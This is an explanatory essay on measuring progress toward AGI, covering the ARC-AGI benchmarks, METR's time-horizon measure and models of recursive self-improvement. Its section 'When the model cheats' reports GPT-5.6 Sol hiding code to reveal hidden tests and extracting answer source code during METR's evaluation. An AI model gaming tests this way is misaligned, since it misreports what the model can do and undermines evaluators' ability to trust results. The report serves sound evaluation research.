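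The gold medal could easily have been weaker evidence about AGI. In 2022, a former Olympiad silver medallist who had helped to judge a harder contest warned Christiano that gold was easier for a machine than he assumed. Software could probably already solve most of the geometry by brute calculation. The 2015 paper had so many problems that could be solved mechanically that a specialised AI might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the hardest. If a system like that had won gold, people would have learned mostly about the Olympiad, and Christiano's move to 40% would have been too large. He had decided how far to update without saying what kind of system had to win. The system that won was fairly general, so his update looks reasonable.

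The medal was still not the fire alarm that AISafety.info had imagined, because people did not agree that general human-level reasoning would soon follow.

### A bet against short timelines

In 2022, someone wrote online that there was more than a 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against this view in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They would stake up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026. The table gives each event with Barnett's later opinion of it.

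| Event | What Barnett thought afterwards |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing gets 25%, so 80% need not show much competence |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Programs could pass its checks without being correct |
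| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard it was |
| A training run on hardware worth $1 billion, or of equivalent size | It only required existing growth to continue for 3.5 years |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at near-human speed | He still thought he was right |
| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

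Barnett conceded the bet on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he was fairly sure he would. Besiroglu conceded in December. In about 2025, a reader noted that all the benchmark and mathematics conditions had been met, but the robot and Tesla conditions had not.

Results on MATH had first shaken Barnett's confidence. The best published score when he made the bet was 6.9%, and within three months a Google model called Minerva passed 50%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and read them carefully for the first time. Many were simple, and ordinary calculation software could solve some of them. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already three years old. He concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics, and brought his median date for AGI forward by only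 a few years.

One of the people betting against Barnett disagreed, arguing that if MATH was that easy, existing models had been better at mathematics than anyone had measured, which was a reason to expect AGI sooner. Barnett replied that he had already thought the models could do routine problems. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to people with different prior beliefs. Someone who had believed that models couldn't do even routine problems should have learned a lot about AI from Minerva, while someone who shared Barnett's beliefs should have learned mostly about MATH.

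The two sides also hadn't agreed on what losing the bet would mean. One reader argued that if slow progress would have discredited the warning about the next three to seven years, fast progress should make people accept it. But the evidence need not be equally strong in both directions. If an AI close to AGI would almost certainly be able to do most of the things on the list, failure to do them is strong evidence that AGI is not close. Success is much weaker evidence that AGI is close, because an AI nowhere near AGI might also do most of them.

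Barnett rejected the reader's conclusion because he thought AI could do very well on benchmarks long before it changed the world. He still moved his own dates earlier. His median for AI that scores very highly on college exams went from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition went from about 2070 to 2047. He wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that he would lean towards transformative AI before 2039 if he left out coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and the chance that he was fundamentally wrong.

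### ARC-AGI

Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult. François Chollet, an AI researcher, tried to design a benchmark whose difficulty would not depend on how much a system had practised. He published it in 2019, and it is now called ARC-AGI-1. Along with it, he defined AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve new problems that nobody designed or trained it for.

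Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. People take about 30 seconds per task. Every task has its own rule and none requires language or facts about the world, so in principle nobody can prepare for the test.

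In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) repeats this test. Chollet never claimed that beating a single version of the benchmark would show that AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, therefore builds a new version when AI catches up with the old one.

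ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved around 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and language models did badly even as they grew larger. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but the rules are more complicated, and each task takes people about five minutes. The best models initially scored below 10%. By November, the winner of a competition that limited computing power had reached 24%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% with software from the company Poetiq that made it check and revise its answers. The software raised the cost per task from 81 cents to $31. In February 2026, Google reported a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

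Some of this progress probably came from training on similar tasks. The foundation keeps the scored tasks private, but a company can have a model invent millions of tasks like them, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. Chollet and colleagues believe something like this happened, intentionally or not. While solving one task, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only the numbers and didn't mention the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues can't tell how much this familiarity helped.

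The Tiny Recursive Model, by the researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, is another reason for caution about benchmark scores. It has 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), whereas large language models have many billions. It can't hold a conversation or write a program, yet it scored 45% on ARC-AGI version 1 and 8% on version 2. A score of 45% would be much stronger evidence of progress towards AGI if it came from a general-purpose model that had not been trained on such puzzles.

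### Version 3 and the test software

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games on a 64-by-64 grid with a handful of controls. A player gets no instructions and doesn't know the goal, so it has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning and then win, over several levels. The foundation made the private games different in kind from the public ones to make practice less useful.

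An AI that takes *a* actions to finish a level scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap, where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful human needs. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished only the first level of every game, with three times as many actions as the human, would score 0.7% overall.

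When the benchmark was released, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The foundation contrasted these scores with those of humans, who it says can solve 100% of the games. But it established only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so an average person might well fail some of them.

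The foundation was also looking for games that are easy for people and hard for AI. This reverses the selection argument, because such a benchmark starts with the tasks on which AI looks worst. A score near zero at its release therefore doesn't show that AI has made little progress toward AGI. Programs built specially for such games could already do better. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that one of them, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% in a 2025 preview, though on different games.

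A language model needs other software to play these games. This software, called a harness, shows the model the screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can see. The harness can make more difference than the choice of model. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the special harness. The researchers had in effect supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game, and the foundation decided to exclude such harnesses from its official scores.

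OpenAI thought the foundation's minimal set-up was holding its models back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results from letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its private reasoning between moves and condense a long history instead of losing it. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

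When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the private games at several settings for how long the model reasons before it moves.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness using OpenAI's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

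The 99.9% score spread widely, often alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two weren't comparable because Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web, which admits making this mistake in its own coverage, gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The 62.7% score is the right one for measuring progress over time, because Sol was scored on the same test. The 99.9% score is arguably a better guide to what Astra can do, because the standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write for itself, whereas the human players could remember what they had just seen. OpenAI's features also contain no strategies for these games and are useful for any long task, so the objection to the earlier special harness doesn't apply. ARC Prize, however, thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the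 standard harness. It now publishes both scores.

Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI also trained Astra on similar games. The company had certainly studied the benchmark closely by July.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize had itself forecast that AI would go on needing many more actions than people, even in games it solved. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that its forecast failed and says that Astra has surpassed people on its measure of efficiency. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, calling the model a "meaningful step change".

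But the foundation said it was not claiming Astra is AGI, and Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking. The foundation had warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It also points out that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

These are good reasons. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra has shown this ability in one family of games. Those games don't require a player to negotiate with a client, decide which problem is worth solving or keep a project going for months.

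Chollet's own test is harder to apply. Repeated failures to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI don't prove that creating them is impossible. The foundation is considering open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself for the next generation of benchmarks, but most people can't produce an important innovation on request. If the designers can only find tasks that are hard for experts too, the gap Chollet described will have closed, at least for short tasks on a screen, even if AI's first scores on the new benchmark are near zero.

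How long each version of the benchmark lasts might be a better indicator than any single score. Version 1 lasted about five years, version 2 about one year and version 3 about six months. People may be running out of tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI, or companies may now be working on the benchmark much harder than anyone did in 2019. Three versions are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

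With OpenAI's features, ARC-AGI-3 is now saturated: the best systems score near the maximum. A much better model than Astra could gain only a tenth of a percentage point. A benchmark measures progress only while scores are between the bottom and the top, and leading models crossed that range in half a year. Measures without a fixed maximum, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete, are partly meant to avoid this problem.

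### When a score is informative

A result deserves the most weight if the system used a general method, if it had not seen the test or close copies of it, and if somebody had said beforehand what success would mean.

| Result | Was the method general? | Was the test unseen? | Was the meaning fixed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | No | Yes, a live opponent | No |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Among board games | Yes, a live opponent | No |
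| 90% on Winograd schemas, 2019 | Mostly | No, the problems were public | No, the panellist forecast only the score |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Mostly | Yes, new problems | Yes, by Christiano |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Apparently | Yes, private games | Only that it would not prove AGI |

A narrow method or a leaked test lets a system succeed even if AGI is decades away, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to one. Estimating the ratio beforehand stops people from choosing it after they know the result, though it doesn't make the result more informative. For example, someone might have estimated in March 2026 that a benchmark score had a 15% chance of rising to 60% by September if AGI was near, and a 5% chance if it was far away. If the score did reach 60%, she should have tripled her odds on AGI being near. Someone who first thought about it in September, after the rise, will find it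 hard to say honestly how surprised she would have been.

### Moving the goalposts

People who expect AGI soon often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by saying that a task requires real intelligence, then deciding that it doesn't once a machine has done it.

Yudkowsky thought people who made this complaint overlooked the selection argument. If a machine wins at chess by methods that are useless for anything else, chess was a poor test of general intelligence, and a sceptic is right to stop using it as one. The foundation behind ARC-AGI has a stronger defence, because it said from the start of version 3 that the benchmark would need new versions as AI improved.

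A sceptic who is surprised by an AI feat must have been wrong about how hard the task was, how good AI had become, or both. If she always concludes that the task was easier than she thought, no feat can change her mind. If this keeps happening, she should suspect that the remaining tasks are also easier than she thinks, including the ones that make her think AGI is far off.

She could reply that selection would produce a run of such surprises even if her judgement were right on average. She could check this by scoring every item on a list she made in advance, instead of only those that AI achieved first. The list that Barnett and Besiroglu published is short, but it can be scored this way. They bet that at most one of seven events would happen by 2026, and at least four did, which is too many to blame on one badly chosen task. They underestimated how quickly AI would improve at computer work,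 though apparently not how quickly it would improve at washing dishes.

Barnett changed his view of what MATH measured, which looks like moving the goalposts, but he also paid his opponents and brought his date for a radical transformation forward by more than twenty years. It is harder to defend a sceptic who changes the test but not her dates, or an enthusiast who compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because those scores come from different tests.

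## The length of tasks that AI can complete

A single feat shows that AI has reached some level, but not how fast it is improving. Two people who watched AlphaGo win could agree on what the win meant and still disagree by decades about when AGI would follow. A series of measurements on one scale gives a rate of progress, which forecasters can extrapolate and later check. Using many tasks also makes the selection problem less serious, because one unexpectedly easy task hardly changes an average over two hundred.

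Ordinary benchmarks don't form such a series. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that in 2013 someone might have used past scores to estimate how well computers would recognise speech in 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Each benchmark has its own units, and nobody has yet built benchmarks that will be hard enough for the models of 2035.

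*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time a skilled person needs to do a task as a common unit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in that unit, that it completes with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes people about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes about an hour. Making a trading simulation run thirty times faster takes about eight hours.

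They paid professionals with around five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Then they ran each model about eight times on each task and recorded whether it passed. Success fell fairly steadily as the logarithm of the human time rose, so for each model they fitted a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

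A model with a 50% horizon of h = 4 hours and a slope parameter of β = 1 should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If β were 0.6, the curve would be shallower and the 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be four hours.

The horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though people often mistake it for how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than a person. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the stated length, so it isn't 50% for each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours and always failed at another third.

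### The readings

In 2019, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the models it could still run. The first five rows of the table use these new estimates.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
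| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The figure for Sol counts its attempts to cheat as failures, which turns out to matter a great deal.

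In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. A penalty on steep curves had made every curve slightly too shallow, which exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The table's January figures predate this correction, so the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. The effect on the trend is small, since a 20% cut equals about a third of one doubling.

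The choice of period matters more. METR's January data give a doubling time of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 (interval 107 to 161), and 89 days for those since 2024. The fit since 2024 uses the fewest models. Either progress sped up around 2024, or the apparent speedup is an artifact of the test.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed that easier range in 2024, which would make the trend since then look faster than it was.

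But the easy stretch can't explain all of the speed. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives o1 a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, which was already past that stretch. The horizon reached 12 hours about 14 months later, in February 2026, so it doubled roughly every 100 days. A more cautious figure of seven hours for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of about 125 days. That is still much shorter than 196 days, though two endpoints are weak evidence for a rate.

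### From sixteen hours to a working month

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so 16 hours is a natural place to start an extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues had chosen one month of work, about 167 hours, as the target, partly because new employees often become worth their pay after about that long. That is 10.4 times the starting point, or 3.4 doublings.

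| Models fitted | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | Date, if the frontier was at 16 hours in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 665 days | March 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 440 days | July 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 days | March 2027 |

Even the latest of these dates is more than a year before mid-2029, the central estimate Kwa and colleagues published in 2025, because models released since then have exceeded the long-run trend.

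The starting point is as uncertain as the rate. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans about 3.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, forecasts that start from opposite ends of that interval differ by about sixteen months. Requiring 80% reliability at the same task length also pushes the date back. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a fivefold gap adds 2.3 doublings, or about ten months at the same rate.

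### Why a month-long horizon would not be AGI

Some people think an AI that could complete month-long tasks would be close to AGI. Kwa and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who argued that if an AI could beat most knowledgeable people who had a month for the same task, it could also found start-ups and make new scientific discoveries. But Ngo meant tasks of every kind, and METR's suite covers little outside software and research engineering.

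METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work. The horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. If those horizons also doubled every 131 days, they would be about two years behind. An AGI has to be good at nearly all intellectual work, so when it arrives depends on the slowest domains.

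The human times also come from people who were new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to make to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for longer jobs, a month of a contractor's work would take someone who knew the code between one and four days. A model with a month-long horizon might therefore replace a capable newcomer but still be a poor substitute for someone who already knows the code.

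The measure becomes vague for projects lasting months. In a note for METR (2026), one of its lead authors asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. He says there is no right answer, because none of the tasks used in the measure involve going back and forth with a person.

To predict a date for AGI from the trend, a forecaster must therefore assume how long a horizon is enough, at what reliability, and how far other kinds of work lag behind software. She must also decide whether the doubling time will stay constant. Kwa and colleagues kept it constant by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart, whereas the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lets it shrink.

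There is a decent argument that the doublings will get faster. An AGI could do any task a person could, however long, so its horizon would in a sense be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if AGI is coming at all, the growth should speed up at some point. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic may be an early sign of this.

Small differences in the speed-up lead to large differences in the date. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 1,310 days, or 3.6 years. If each took only 2% less, they would take 18 years. Over the first three doublings, which take about a year, the two paths differ by just 30 days, and no measurement of time horizons is nearly precise enough to detect that. METR's note raises the same problem with the AI Futures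 model, where the equivalent setting can move the arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### Too few long tasks

Even after the January expansion, only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people successfully on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours.

The shortage had affected earlier results too. *How to game the METR plot* argues that much of what people believed about progress in 2025 depended on 14 tasks lasting one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and at none of those lasting two to four. The fitted curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, which doesn't describe either result well.

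The fitted curve can also give perverse results near the limit of the task suite. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this was a strictly better performance. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the fitting procedure could account for those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which extended it to longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done so well on five public research-engineering tasks, which Anthropic said it had not used in training. METR calls the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR's David Rein has stressed that this is meant literally.

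METR's main reply is that the slope of the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. If the suite contains easy eight-hour tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the doubling time will hardly change. An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It allowed for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times, however, could more than double or halve the horizons.

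This defence fails if the errors grow with task length. METR might have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data. METR also had to guess the lengths of most of its longest tasks, so it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The long-run trend could hold despite such mistakes because it covers a range of more than ten thousand to one, but the 89-day trend is more sensitive to them.

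A more basic objection is that human time is the wrong unit. *The latest AI scaling graph* praises the care that went into the tasks but calls human time a flawed measure of their difficulty. The measure is certainly imprecise. A task that takes a person an hour may be tedious but trivial for a machine, and METR acknowledges that on another benchmark, made up of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no relation to whether a model could do it. Still, within METR's own suite, human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success. That is enough to track progress on similar tasks, but not to predict what a model with a twelve-hour horizon could do in an accountant's office.

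### When the model cheats

In METR's June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. On one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. On another, it extracted the hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR (2026) scored these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
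|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest figures are more than four doublings apart, so the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate more than a year of progress would at one doubling every 131 days. None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success rewards the model for finding flaws in a test, which is a real skill but not the one the test is meant to measure. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the evidence from several of the longest tasks, where METR needed it most.

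METR said it considered none of the three numbers robust. It looked at other benchmark scores and the general trend instead, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

The most common objection is that the tasks are too neat. In METR's suite, a computer can mark every answer, the instructions are complete, and mistakes the model makes along the way have few consequences. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that because of these features and a small, unrepresentative sample of human workers, the results are almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace office workers.

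Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both messier and tidier tasks. That suggests messiness delays progress without stopping it. But even the messiest task in a suite that a computer can mark is tidy compared with most jobs, so the comparison can't settle the matter. There is also reason to expect the gap between tidy and messy tasks to widen, because companies train models on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers, which gives them the most practice at the kinds of tasks that suit METR's method.

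*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, uses data from inside the companies to argue that the tasks AI can do in real research are far shorter than METR's chart implies. It also argues that the length of tasks AI can complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected. The first claim looks right, because OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, when METR's horizons for the best models were above ten hours.

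The case for slower growth is weaker. OpenAI also estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. In March, their success rate on tasks half as long was only 23%. So at success rates in that range, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Both sides may be right, if models are getting better at long tasks they sometimes complete but remain unreliable at shorter ones.

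### Half the time or nearly always

An employer has little use for a worker who fails half of their assignments without saying which ones. METR thinks some work needs 98% reliability before it is worth handing over, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Based on the curve, the model in the earlier example with a four-hour horizon would have a 98% horizon of about five minutes.

The five-minute figure is unreliable because the curve has only two parameters and METR has no good data at such high success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, and even a few faulty tasks would spoil the result. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's measured horizon would be zero.

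METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at about the same rate in its original study, every 207 and 204 days, and it expects the same of horizons at higher reliabilities. If so, an employer who needs 98% reliability has to wait longer but will see the same trend. But the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has not stayed constant. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Some of that gap comes from the shallow-curve problem, since the altered data that cut the 50% horizon to nine hours also raised the 80% horizon to over two hours, which would bring the gap back to roughly fourfold.

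### What would count as fast or slow

The trend is most useful if people say in advance what they expect. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, did so in January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too low.

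Starting from five hours in late November 2025, the three fitted rates give the following expectations.

| Doubling time | Late June 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 11 hours | about 20 hours |
| 131 days | 16 hours | about 40 hours |
| 89 days | 27 hours | about 115 hours |

A reading well below 20 hours at the end of 2026 would mean that progress had fallen behind even the long-run trend, and timelines that assumed otherwise should lengthen. A reading well above 115 hours would mean that progress had outpaced the fastest of the three trends. But the suite that METR used until the autumn was reliable only up to 16 hours, too low to measure any of the values expected in the last column. As a result, Sol's reading in June was on the slowest trend when cheating counted as failure, but far above the fastest when cheating was left out.

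The measure failed at this point because a test can locate a model's limit only if it includes enough tasks that the model can't do. As models improve, those tasks get longer, and timing people on them takes more work. Kwa and colleagues needed 2,529 hours of human work to time their original suite. Timing three people on each of ten month-long tasks would take about 5,000 hours, and many attempts would fail. Each attempt would also last at least a month, during which the frontier might move by a quarter of a doubling. Finding out whether AI has a horizon of 40 hours or 400 therefore takes far more work than finding out whether it was two hours or four did in 2025, when the answer made little practical difference, but the answer now matters much more.

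METR published a replacement suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities, in the rest of its title, as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. They were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, and when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. A score of zero gives no rate of progress, so it can't show whether models will design a useful test in one year or ten.

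## How much of AI research is done by AI

Many forecasters think the strongest sign that AGI is near would be AI doing most AI research. Like a high benchmark score, this would show how capable AI has become, but it would also shorten the time remaining if it sped up research. If AGI were ten years away at last year's pace of research, and AI permanently doubled that pace, AGI would be five years away.

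Forecasters have mostly had to estimate AI's share of AI research indirectly. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that some extrapolate the growth of computing power to the point where they guess AI will match a top researcher, while others extrapolate METR's time horizons. Both methods rely on what is easy to measure. The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons leave out much of what researchers do, such as running five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

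AI improving AI is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). METR (2026) warns that some people use the term for any contribution AI makes to its own development, and others only for AI that develops itself without people. AI already contributes a good deal but still needs people, so "RSI has begun" means little unless the speaker defines RSI.

### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is. In their model, research makes algorithms more efficient, so the same computing power trains a better AI, which then adds to the next round of research. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without any more staff or chips. The condition is

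r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The term e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and c converts proportional gains in efficiency into points. If c is 6.5, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points.

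Cunningham and colleagues set r at one, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5 from how scores rise with training compute. The loop therefore sustains itself only if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

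The actual gain is probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable speed-up. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

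Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. AI then gains about seven points, which at 9% a point multiplies research effort by about 1.9. But improvements get harder to find, so research effort has to triple to keep the same pace. Progress would slow unless more staff and chips made up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues call this calibration very rough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year. The table gives r × e × c for some of these values, with everything else unchanged. The twofold row uses the top of the range from METR's survey of technical workers on the value of their work.

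| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The calculation implies that the loop already sustains itself only if both of the higher figures are correct. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain from each point has probably been rising, so the calculation is better evidence about the state of the loop in early 2026 than about its future.

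A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a lot. In the simplest version of the model, if staff and chips keep growing as before, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − s). At a strength of 0.56, the pace more than doubles and then levels off. So if we see the pace double, we can't conclude that progress will run away.

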